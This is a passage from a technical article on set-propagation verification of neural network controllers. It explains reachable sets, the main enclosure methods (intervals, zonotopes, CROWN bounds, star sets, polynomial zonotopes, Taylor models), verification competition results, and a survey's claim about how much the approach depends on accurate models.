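# Set-propagation verification of neural network controllers and its dependence on accurate, deterministic system models

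## The verification problem and the claim about its limits

A neural controller is a neural network that takes as input the state of a machine, or data from its sensors, and outputs a control command such as a steering angle or motor torque. Engineers train these networks by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by having them imitate a human or a conventional controller, and have applied them to cars, robots, heating systems and mid-air collision avoidance. A trained network is a formula with many fitted numbers, and engineers cannot tell from reading those numbers whether the machine will ever hit something.

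Set-propagation verification is a family of methods that try to prove that a machine run by a neural network controller will not reach a dangerous state within a chosen time. A program begins with the set of all states in which the machine may start. It computes a set that contains every state the machine can reach one step later, then repeats the process from each new set until the end time. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the machine cannot reach one in that time from any of the starting states. The proof relies entirely on equations that describe the machine. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this dependence the fundamental limit of the approach in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of formal methods for learned robot controllers.

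### Why test runs cannot prove safety

The ordinary way to check a controller is to simulate runs from some starting states and look for accidents. In *POLAR-Express*, a paper on a verification tool of the same name, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that such runs can never prove that every trajectory from a starting set misses an obstacle. The starting set usually reflects uncertainty about the true state. For example, a localisation system may place a robot to within a few centimetres, and the robot could be anywhere in that region. The region contains infinitely many points, so a finite number of runs leaves nearly all of them untested.

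A finer grid of test points is of limited help. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* of Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), which documents a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, includes a quadrotor benchmark in which six numbers, describing position and velocity, may each start anywhere in an interval. Testing a hundred values per interval takes 10¹² runs and still leaves gaps between neighbouring values. The gaps matter because a network's output can change sharply over a short distance. Image classifiers, for example, can change their answer after a barely perceptible edit to the picture. A bound on how fast neighbouring runs can drift apart would close the gaps. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that samples the starting states densely and uses an estimated bound of this kind to certify the states in between. But the bound must hold for every state in the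 gaps, so the certificate is only as reliable as the bound.

Proving properties of a network on its own is also not enough to show that the system it controls is safe. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Its design relied on a very large lookup table, which a set of 45 neural networks then replaced at a thousandth of the size. Much of the verification literature has checked these networks for properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn". In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) observe that such properties do not guarantee safety, because a collision also depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn and on what the network advises a second later. They therefore analysed the networks together with the flight equations. They rounded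 the aircraft states to a grid and searched backwards from collisions for a path that begins at a permitted starting state. When this search failed to rule collisions out, they refined the grid until they found collisions in the original, unrounded system. These collisions cannot be attributed to harsh test conditions, since the analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

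### The closed loop and its reachable sets

The plant is the physical system under control, or the equations that stand for it. In the standard form the plant is a differential equation

ẋ = f(x, u),

where x is a list of state variables (positions, speeds, angles), ẋ is their rate of change and u is the control command. The neural controller is a function u = N(x). Plant and controller together, each feeding the other, make up the closed loop.

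A digital controller does not act continuously. It reads the state at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, and holds its command constant in between, an arrangement that engineers call sample-and-hold. During the k-th control period the loop therefore obeys

uₖ = N(x(kτ)),  ẋ(t) = f(x(t), uₖ) for kτ ≤ t < (k+1)τ.

Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, define the loop in essentially this way. They add two conversion functions, one from the plant's state to the network's input and one from the network's output to the command. They assume that the network takes no time to compute and that each starting state and command determine a single future course of the plant. A tool's proof has to account for the hold, because for most of each period the plant runs on a slightly outdated command. One of the four tools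 in the 2026 competition, immrax, supports only continuous feedback and so analyses a somewhat different loop from the other three.

A verification problem consists of the plant f, the network N and the control period τ, together with a set X₀ of starting states, a time horizon T, and an unsafe set, a goal set or both. Write x(t, x₀) for the state at time t of the run that starts in x₀. The reachable set at time t collects these states over all permitted starts:

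Sₜ = { x(t, x₀) : x₀ ∈ X₀ }.

The loop is safe up to the horizon if no Sₜ with t between 0 and T intersects the unsafe set. It reaches its goal if every run enters the goal set within the time allowed. One way to prove this is to show that Sₜ lies entirely inside the goal set at some moment within that time.

The difficulty is that no algorithm can decide, for nonlinear systems in general, whether a given state belongs to Sₜ. Tools compute an enclosure instead, which is a set guaranteed to contain the true one (the literature also speaks of an over-approximation). A method is sound if it never declares a model safe when the model is unsafe, and enclosures deliver soundness by a short argument, which Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, set out for loops that move in discrete steps. Let Φ be the map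 from the state at one step to the state at the next, with network and plant both inside it. Let Sₖ be the true reachable set after k steps and Eₖ the computed enclosure. The computation starts from E₀ = S₀ and at each step produces some set Eₖ₊₁ that contains Φ(Eₖ). Now suppose that Eₖ contains Sₖ. A larger set has a larger image, so

Eₖ₊₁ ⊇ Φ(Eₖ) ⊇ Φ(Sₖ) = Sₖ₊₁,

and the property passes from each step to the next. The argument places no limit on how much larger than the true set the enclosure may be. It also says nothing about times between steps. If the plant moves continuously, a machine could enter the unsafe set and leave it again between two readings, and a proof has to cover those moments separately. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates concern the discrete map Φ, and they name the further error bounds that would extend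 the proof to continuous time.

### A one-variable example

A system with a single state variable is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. Let the plant be

x⁺ = 1.2x + u,

where x⁺ is the state at the next step. Without control the state grows by a fifth at every step, and a run from x = 1 is past 2 after four steps. The controller is a network with two neurons,

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

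where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. If x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so u = −x. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so again u = −x. The true closed loop is therefore x⁺ = 1.2x − x = 0.2x. From the start set [−1, 1] the reachable sets are [−0.2, 0.2] after one step, [−0.04, 0.04] after two and [−0.008, 0.008] after three.

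A person can find these sets by noticing that the two neurons add up to −x. Verification programs generally bound the network's output by working through its neurons, without simplifying the sum first, and any precision they lose makes their enclosures wider than the sets above.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

Suppose that the states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe. A tool that returns [−0.5, 0.5] after the first step has overestimated the true set by a factor of 2.5, but it still proves that step safe, because the enclosure contains the true set and does not intersect the unsafe set. If the same holds at every step up to the horizon, the tool reports "verified". *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018), an early paper on the subject, states this inference as a lemma. The test for a goal set is stricter, since the whole enclosure has to lie inside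 the goal. If the goal is [−0.1, 0.1], an enclosure of [−0.07, 0.07] after two steps proves that every run has arrived. An enclosure of [−0.12, 0.12] would not prove this, even though every run has in fact arrived.

Now suppose that the tool returns [−1.6, 1.6] after the first step. This too is a correct enclosure of [−0.2, 0.2], but it overlaps the unsafe set. No run reaches the states near 1.6, but the enclosure does not distinguish them from reachable states. A badly trained controller with output −0.1x would make the true loop x⁺ = 1.1x, and a run from x = 1 would reach about 1.61 after five steps, which is unsafe. The interval [−1.7, 1.7] is a correct enclosure at step five for both the good loop and the bad one, so a tool that has only this interval cannot tell them apart. It must therefore return "unknown", a verdict that Xie and Alanwar remark "carries no information" about whether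 the system is safe. This limitation is older than neural controllers. *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) describes methods based on over-approximation as able to verify safety but inconclusive for disproving it.

Verification can end in an unknown verdict even when simulations show no problem. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, a network-controlled spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds. Simulated runs in CORA, one of the participating tools, appear stable, but the computed enclosure grows explosively and CORA cannot verify the benchmark. A user can then split the starting set into smaller pieces, or choose a tighter method, and run the analysis again.

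To return the verdict "falsified", a tool must produce at least one real run that violates the specification. This is often the easier task, since a search can stop at the first bad run it finds. An ordinary simulation is not quite enough, because a numerical solver makes a small error at each step, and a simulated run that barely enters the unsafe set may correspond to a true run that just misses it. CORA therefore simulates random runs first and, if one violates the specification, repeats it with set-based analysis, as Sasaki and colleagues report. If the entire resulting narrow enclosure lies in the unsafe set at some moment, the true run does too. JuliaReach, another tool, uses set-based runs from a chosen starting point for the same purpose.

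### The survey's claim and its four parts

All three verdicts apply to the model f and the network N. The analyzed network can be an exact copy of the one that steers the machine, since both are the same list of numbers, but f is someone's description of a physical object. In February 2026, Manganaris and colleagues wrote that set-propagation methods suffer from a fundamental reliance on "specific formats of highly accurate and deterministic system models". They added that successful demonstrations have mostly been limited to "small, simulated robotic domains", such as quadrotors, simplified autonomous cars and double integrators (point masses whose acceleration the controller sets directly).

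The whole case consists of these two sentences, which come with no supporting argument or citations. They open a paragraph about a different technique, the analysis of how sensitive simulated runs are to their starting conditions, and introduce it as the more flexible option. A survey may reasonably mention in passing what its authors take to be common knowledge, but this claim combines four assertions that could be true or false independently, so each needs its own evidence.

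The survey asserts that the plant must be given in one of a few mathematical forms. This is consistent with the definitions above, which assume that f is a formula that a program can break into parts. A manufacturer's simulator or recorded data may not provide such a formula. The survey does not specify the forms, so it is unclear how restrictive this requirement is.

The computation runs on any model f, but if f is inaccurate, the result can be wrong for the real machine. Suppose the real plant in the example multiplies the state by 1.3 instead of 1.2. The real loop is then x⁺ = 0.3x, and the set [−0.2, 0.2], though correct for the model, does not contain every state the machine can reach after one step. Whether verification needs a *highly* accurate model depends on whether an analyst can include the likely error in the model and still prove something useful.

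"Deterministic" is the most ambiguous word in the claim. In a deterministic model, the present state and command fix the next state. A model with a bounded disturbance adds an unknown input, such as a gust of wind, that can take any value in a stated set, with no probabilities assigned to those values. In a stochastic model, the next state follows a probability distribution. A method could handle bounded disturbances well but stochastic models badly, and the survey's wording does not distinguish between them. Schilling and colleagues say they consider only deterministic plants to simplify the presentation, and they call the extension to nondeterministic plants straightforward.

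The remaining assertion, about the record of demonstrations, can be checked against published results. It is less relevant to the other three than its place in the survey suggests. Demonstrations might be small because suitable models of larger machines do not exist, but they might also be small because, when the plant has many state variables, enclosures grow too large or the computation takes too long. Manganaris and colleagues describe in the preceding paragraphs how quickly errors compounded in the early tools, and a perfect model would not have prevented that.

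## How a set is passed through a neural network

At the start of each control period, the program has an enclosure of the machine's possible states. It must then enclose the commands that the neural controller can output for those states. The controller is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its list of inputs x by a matrix of trained weights W and adds a list of trained offsets b, which gives the affine map z = Wx + b. It then applies a fixed nonlinear activation function, commonly ReLU as in the example controller, to each entry of z separately. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle the activation function.

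According to Wang and colleagues, some early methods approximated the whole network with a simpler function and sampled the input space to bound the error. That sampling required too much computation for systems with more than a few dimensions. Later tools work through the network layer by layer.

A good enclosure gives a narrow range for the command and preserves, as far as possible, which commands go with which states. In the running example, the plant's next state is 1.2x + u. The command u = 1 is harmless at x = −1, but at x = 1 it would push the state out to 2.2. A program that tracks only the range of u must include the second combination, although the controller never produces it.

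### Intervals

The simplest enclosure gives every quantity a lower and an upper limit. Write the box of inputs as a centre c and a list of radii r, so that each input lies within its radius of its centre. After an affine layer the outputs lie in the box with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. The signs do not matter for the radius because, in the worst case, every input sits at whichever end of its range moves the output furthest. ReLU never decreases, so the program applies it to the two endpoints, and [L, U] becomes [ReLU(L), ReLU(U)]. It then moves on to the next layer.

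The example controller is u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the starting states are [−1, 1], with centre 0 and radius 1. The first layer computes z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, which both have centre 0 and radius 1. ReLU turns each into [0, 1], with centre ½ and radius ½. The output weights are −1 and 1, so u has centre −½ + ½ = 0 and radius ½ + ½ = 1. This puts u in [−1, 1], which is its exact range.

This exactness is a coincidence. If the first output weight were 1 instead of −1, the network would compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x| and has the range [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic would give [0, 2], because it treats every neuron as independent of the others and of the input. It therefore allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. For the same reason, the correct range [−1, 1] for u contains no information about x. However, the method takes only about as much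 computation as running the network twice.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes every quantity as a centre plus a sum of terms, each a fixed coefficient times a variable between −1 and 1:

x = c + g₁ε₁ + … + gₚεₚ, with −1 ≤ εᵢ ≤ 1.

A zonotope represents dependence between two quantities through the variables εᵢ they share. An affine layer introduces no error. It maps the centre c to Wc + b and each generator gᵢ to Wgᵢ, and leaves the variables unchanged.

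At a ReLU neuron the program first works out limits L ≤ z ≤ U by setting every variable to its worst value. If L is at least 0, the neuron outputs z unchanged. If U is at most 0, it outputs 0. The neuron is undecided if L is negative and U positive, and then the program encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (L, 0) and (U, U), so its slope is

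λ = U/(U − L).

The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. The band between them has the constant height −λL. With μ = −λL/2, the program can therefore replace the neuron's output by

λz + μ + με,

where ε is a new variable between −1 and 1. Each undecided neuron adds one such error term.

In the example x = ε₁, and both neurons have L = −1 and U = 1, so λ = ½ and μ = ¼. The neurons output

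h₁ = ½x + ¼ + ¼ε₂ and h₂ = −½x + ¼ + ¼ε₃,

and the command is

u = h₂ − h₁ = −x + ¼ε₃ − ¼ε₂, or u = −x ± 0.5.

The range is now [−1.5, 1.5], which is 1.5 times as wide as with intervals. But the enclosure still links the command to the state. At x = 1 the command lies between −1.5 and −0.5, which excludes the combination x = 1, u = 1. For the network that computes |x|, the zonotope gives the narrower range. The terms ½x and −½x cancel, and the result is exactly [0, 1], where intervals gave [0, 2]. Neither method always gives the narrower range, so a program may compute both and keep the tighter limits.

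JuliaReach uses zonotopes to enclose the outputs of its neural controllers. The main computational burden is the growing list of variables, since a network with thousands of undecided neurons adds thousands of terms, and every later layer must multiply all of them.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

The two lines around a neuron can have different slopes. A linear relaxation is any pair of linear lower and upper bounds that hold on the neuron's interval. The widely used CROWN method builds on such pairs, and *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses it to bound controllers. For an undecided ReLU neuron, the upper line is again λ(z − L). The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, because every such line lies below the graph.

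To find an upper bound on one output, the program proceeds as follows.

1. It computes limits L and U for every hidden neuron.
2. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
3. It replaces every neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and every neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. This leaves a weighted sum of that layer's z values.
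4. It substitutes z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the layer before, and repeats the replacement until only the input x remains.

Exchanging the roles of the lines gives the lower bound. The result is a pair of linear functions that enclose the network on the whole input box:

A₁x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂.

The program converts these linear expressions in the inputs into numbers only at the end, so contributions from different neurons can cancel first. For an upper bound, it sets each input with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient to the bottom. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

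The limits in the first step can come from interval arithmetic, which is fast, or from applying CROWN to the earlier layers, which is slower but usually gives tighter limits. Jafarpour and colleagues note that interval propagation is the special case in which all the bounding lines are flat, and that the bounds tighten as the input box shrinks. If the box is a single point, the two linear functions are equal at that point.

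In the example, the upper bound on u = h₂ − h₁ needs the upper line for h₂, which is ½ − ½x, and the lower line for h₁, which is αx. Together they give

u ≤ ½ − (½ + α)x.

With α = ½, this upper bound and the corresponding lower bound reproduce the zonotope result, u = −x ± 0.5. The upper bound's largest value on [−1, 1] is 1 + α, so setting α = 0 gives u ≤ 1. The lower bound improves to −1 in the same way, so the range is exact.

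α,β-CROWN, a verification tool that builds on CROWN, automatically searches for good slopes. It treats the slopes of all undecided neurons as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Every permitted slope gives a correct bound, so the method remains sound whenever the search stops.

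The best slope depends on how the bound is used. With α = 0, the enclosure is u = −0.5x ± 0.5, and one step of the plant, 1.2x + u, gives a state in [−1.2, 1.2]. With α = ½, the same step gives [−0.7, 0.7], even though the range of u is wider. Some closed-loop tools therefore use the linear functions themselves rather than only the range of u. Sasaki and colleagues describe how CROWN-Reach, another of the four tools in the 2026 closed-loop competition, combines CROWN's bounds symbolically with its enclosure of the plant.

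### Star sets and exact results

A star set also consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but the weights may have to satisfy any list of linear inequalities:

{ c + Va : Ca ≤ d }.

Here the columns of V are the vectors, a is the list of weights, and C and d define the inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each weight lies between −1 and 1. An affine layer changes c and V but not the inequalities, so the resulting set is exact.

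The program can also pass a star through ReLU exactly by splitting the star. At each neuron whose input z can be either positive or negative, it divides the star into one part with the added inequality z ≥ 0, where the neuron outputs z, and another with z ≤ 0, where the neuron outputs 0. ReLU is linear on each part, so neither needs an error term. After the last layer, the union of all the parts is the exact output set.

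The example needs only one cut, at x = 0, because the sign of x determines whether each neuron is active. On both parts, the computed output is exactly u = −x, which the zonotope could only enclose to within 0.5.

Cutting at k undecided neurons produces up to 2ᵏ stars. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, so the number of stars could be as high as 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The actual number is usually far smaller because one cut often decides other neurons too, as in the example. But each star still requires solving linear programs (maximising a linear function under linear inequalities) to find the limits of neurons.

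Star sets also allow an inexact analysis that needs less computation because it avoids cuts. The program gives an undecided neuron's output a new weight h and requires h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ λ(z − L). These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent graph. In the example, this relaxation gives the exact range [−1, 1] and preserves much of the command's dependence on x. It fixes the command at −1 for x = 1 and at 1 for x = −1, and its largest error is 0.5, at x = 0. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, starts with a similar relaxed analysis, moves to a tighter one if the first fails, and uses exact splitting as a last resort. Ladner and colleagues report that the exact analysis can return the complete set of inputs that violate a property.

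### Polynomial zonotopes

Intervals, zonotopes and single stars are convex, which means they contain the line segment between any two of their points. A layer's true output set is often not convex. In the example, as x runs from −1 to 1, the pair (h₁, h₂) traces an L from (0, 1) to the origin and then to (1, 0). Any convex set that encloses this L must also contain (½, ½), the midpoint between its ends, although h₁ and h₂ are never both positive.

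A polynomial zonotope can bend around such a corner. It has the form of a zonotope, except that a term may contain powers and products of the shared variables, such as ε₁² or ε₁ε₂. The pair (ε₁, ε₁²), for example, traces an arc of a parabola. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for neural controllers. To pass one through an activation function, a program approximates the function by a polynomial on the neuron's interval and adds a term that covers the error. A good quadratic for ReLU on [−1, 1] gives

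ReLU(z) = ½z² + ½z + 1/16 ± 1/16.

The error is a quarter of the straight band's ±¼. Both neurons in the example now contain the term ½x², so h₁ − h₂ = x ± ⅛ and h₁ + h₂ = x² + ⅛ ± ⅛. If h₁ and h₂ are equal, x lies within ⅛ of 0 and their sum is below 0.27. The enclosure therefore excludes the point (½, ½), where the sum is 1. The two squares cancel in the command, which leaves u = −x ± ⅛.

This precision requires many terms. Squaring a sum of p terms produces about p²/2 products, and the next layer squares the result again, so a tool has to merge small terms into the error from time to time. According to Sasaki and colleagues, many operations on these sets nevertheless take only polynomial time, and CORA can refine its approximation of individual neurons to obtain tighter enclosures. Wang and colleagues point out that the variables in a polynomial zonotope are not those of the system's starting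 state, so the set does not express the current state as a function of the starting state. Their tool, POLAR-Express, uses Taylor models (a polynomial plus an error interval), which do express this relationship.

### Tanh and sigmoid

Many controllers use tanh or the sigmoid function, which are smooth S-shaped curves. Interval arithmetic works unchanged, because both functions are increasing and the program can apply them to the endpoints. For a zonotope, let λ be the smaller of the slopes of the function φ at L and U. The slope of an S-shaped curve on an interval is smallest at one of the endpoints, so φ(z) − λz never decreases and lies between its values at L and U. This gives a band with slope λ. For tanh on [−1, 1], the band is 0.42z ± 0.34.

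CROWN also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Jafarpour and colleagues assume only that the slope of the activation function stays between 0 and 1. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a smooth neuron does not become exactly linear when its input interval is split at 0. Splitting the interval [−1, 1] at 0 halves the height of the tanh band from 0.68 to 0.34, and more splits shrink it further, but no finite number removes the error. Exact splitting with star sets therefore works for ReLU and other piecewise linear functions, but not for tanh.

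### Why exact answers can be expensive

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the exponential number of pieces. Deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's input and output is NP-complete, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver of the same name. Verifying a property means showing that no input satisfies the conditions for a violation. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

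A benchmark in the VNN-COMP 2026 report shows how a ReLU network can encode a classic NP-complete problem: deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated formulas, each a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", all of which must be true, and encoded each formula as a network. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with n inputs between 0 and 1, m + 2n hidden neurons and two outputs.

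One construction represents the variables A, B and C of a logical formula by network inputs a, b and c, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause "A or not B or C" is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is false. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(a) − 2ReLU(a − ½), which is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values, and requiring it to be at most 0 rules out inputs between 0 and 1. A program that can decide whether some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 can therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

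The theorem concerns methods that always reach a definite answer. Interval arithmetic and a single CROWN pass are fast on every network, but they may return "unknown". Complete tools usually combine such fast bounds with splitting, in a scheme known as branch and bound:

1. Bound the output over the whole input set with a cheap relaxation, and stop if the bound proves the property.
2. Search for an input that violates the property, and stop if one turns up.
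3. Otherwise split the problem in two and treat each part in the same way.

Branch and bound can split either the input box or an undecided neuron, which it divides into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. Unlike exact star-set analysis, it leaves neurons undecided wherever the relaxation already suffices. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Its developers state in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that PyRAT always reaches an answer on ReLU networks given enough time.

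When α,β-CROWN splits a neuron, it must also use the condition that defines each branch. In the example's branch x ≥ 0, h₁ equals x, and the old upper line for h₂ gives the bound u ≤ ½ − 1.5x. On the original box [−1, 1], the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 2 at x = −1, which is outside the branch. For any β ≥ 0, βx is non-negative inside the branch, so the program can add it to the upper bound and the bound stays true there. With β = 1.5, the bound is ½ everywhere. The program could have shrunk the box instead in this example, but in a deep network the condition concerns a hidden neuron, and the inputs that satisfy it generally do not form a box. The program adjusts β along with the slopes α. It can also add inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values, and for small networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles the yes-or-no choices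 directly.

The theorem implies that no rule for choosing splits keeps branch and bound fast on all networks, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. It does not show how often the hard cases occur. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends Reluplex to image-processing networks, explains that Reluplex may have to split some neurons to guarantee that it finishes but often does not need to. Manino's formulas had up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved all 100 of his instances within the time limit. If a tool meets a hard case, it runs out of time and returns "unknown", the same verdict that a loose enclosure produces.

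### How large the networks can be

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks without a plant attached. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance. α,β-CROWN won, and a selection of its results follows. An instance counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

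| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

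When Reluplex appeared, it could reportedly handle networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could. Verifying the ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN had less trouble with VGG16, the largest network in the table, than with transformers that have under a thousandth of its parameters. This is partly because of how the properties were chosen. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel vary, while the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the instances that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinearity than ReLU networks do. Selection also affects the results on the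 hardest image benchmark, where α,β-CROWN did best, solving 38 of 60 instances. The benchmark's designer chose 18 of the 60 because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds. Only about 5% of the 60,000 properties he drew from had timed out.

A sound method can still be implemented incorrectly. In the regular track, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck, which came second and was written with an AI coding assistant over two months, received none. ACT reported all 200 transformer instances as verified, 77 more than the winner. But it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark was unlikely to reveal false results because its designers had filtered out most instances with known counterexamples. Rounding can also cause errors, because many methods assume exact arithmetic.

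Neural controllers are small by these standards. In the closed-loop competition, the controller for adaptive cruise control has five layers of 20 neurons, and the one for a unicycle model has a single hidden layer of 500. Current tools can easily handle a single pass through a network of this size. However, the comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of verifying controllers, because VNN-COMP requires only a yes-or-no answer about one pass through the network. A closed-loop tool needs an enclosure of the command that is still useful after it enters the plant's equations, and a new one in every control period. The information an enclosure retains about the state is therefore as important as its width.

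| Representation | What it keeps | What it loses | Cost | Example controller on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Limits of each quantity | All links between neurons, and between command and state | About two runs of the network | u in [−1, 1] |
| Zonotopes | Linear links through shared variables | Non-convex shape; some precision at each undecided neuron | One new term per undecided neuron | u = −x ± 0.5 |
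| Linear bounds (CROWN) | A linear lower and upper bound in terms of the input | Everything between the two bounds | A backward pass for each set of bounds; more if the program optimises slopes | u = −x ± 0.5, or the exact range with other slopes |
| Star sets with splitting | The exact output set of a ReLU network | Nothing for ReLU; not exact for tanh or sigmoid | Linear programs, and up to 2ᵏ pieces for k undecided neurons | u = −x, in two pieces |
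| Polynomial zonotopes | Curved links and non-convex shapes | The approximation error at each neuron | Many products of terms, which the tool must merge | u = −x ± 0.125 |

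## How a set is passed through the plant's equations

Once a program has enclosed the possible commands, it must enclose every state the plant can reach up to the controller's next reading. This was easy in the earlier examples because the plant's equation gives the next state directly as 1.2x + u. Most plants are instead described by a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), which gives only the rate of change. The command stays constant during a control period, so the program can treat it as another state variable, with an uncertain starting value and a rate of change of zero. The program must then solve the differential equation for a whole set of starting values.

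An ordinary numerical solver follows one run at a time and returns approximate states at a list of times. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, point out that the error estimates of such solvers are not guaranteed. A safety proof needs an enclosure that contains every run from the starting set at every moment and accounts for the solver's error. Following only the corners of the set is generally not enough, because a run that starts in the interior can end up outside the region that the corner runs span.

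Programs therefore divide time into short steps. For each step, they compute a set that contains every state any run passes through during that step. The sequence of these sets is called a flowpipe. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan trace the name to early work by Feng Zhao. Programs also compute a tighter set for the end of each step and start the next step from it.

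### Intervals alone

An example is the plant ẋ = −x², which describes a body slowed by drag that grows with the square of its speed x. The starting speed x₀ lies in [0.9, 1.1], and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. The exact solution is x₀/(1 + x₀t), so the true set at the end of the step is [0.8257, 0.9910]. Its width shrinks from 0.2 to 0.165 because faster runs lose more speed. Most plants have no such formula, but here it can be used to check the methods.

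The oldest method, which Moore developed in the 1960s, has two stages. The program first looks for a region that no run can leave during the step. It guesses a region B, computes the starting set plus [0, 0.1] · f(B), and checks that the result lies inside B. For the guess [0.75, 1.1], the rate −x² lies between −1.21 and −0.56, so x falls by at most 0.121 during the step. The result is [0.779, 1.1], which lies inside the guess and therefore contains every run throughout the step.

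The second stage uses Taylor's theorem. The state at the end of the step is

x(0.1) = x₀ − 0.1x₀² + 0.005ẍ,

where ẍ = 2x³ at some moment during the step. Since x stays within [0.779, 1.1], the last term lies between 0.0047 and 0.0133. Interval arithmetic then gives [0.784, 1.032] for the whole expression. This is a correct enclosure, but its width is 0.249, about 50% more than the true width. The program has subtracted the largest possible x₀² from the smallest possible x₀, although both come from the same starting speed. As Neher and colleagues observe, the enclosures in this method always become wider from step to step, even when the true sets shrink.

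### One Taylor-model step

Taylor models, which Berz and Makino developed, avoid this loss by keeping the starting state x₀ as a symbol. A Taylor model of a plant's motion consists of a polynomial p(x₀, t) and an interval I. For every permitted x₀ and every time t in the step, the true state lies in p(x₀, t) + I. *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, describes how to find the polynomial and the interval.

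The polynomial comes from rewriting the differential equation as an integral:

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

Picard iteration inserts a guess for x on the right-hand side and takes the result as the next guess. With f(x) = −x² and the constant x₀ as the first guess, it produces

g₀ = x₀
g₁ = x₀ − x₀²t
g₂ = x₀ − x₀²t + x₀³t² − ⅓x₀⁴t³.

The program truncates the result at a chosen order. If it keeps powers of t up to t², the polynomial is

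p = x₀ − x₀²t + x₀³t²,

and further rounds would leave these terms unchanged.

The program must now bound the polynomial's error without knowing the exact solution. It guesses an interval I, inserts p + I into the same integral, and checks whether the result stays within p + I. Let r(s) be any error that stays inside I during the step. The integral turns the curve p + r into a new curve, which differs from p by

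−x₀⁴t³ + ½x₀⁵t⁴ − ⅕x₀⁶t⁵ − ∫₀ᵗ (2pr + r²) ds.

The first three terms come from the truncation and lie between −0.00147 and 0.00008 for all permitted values of x₀ and t. The integral represents how an error in the guess feeds back into the result. For the candidate I = [−0.002, 0.001], it contributes between −0.00022 and 0.00045. The total lies in about [−0.0017, 0.0005], inside the candidate, so the candidate is valid.

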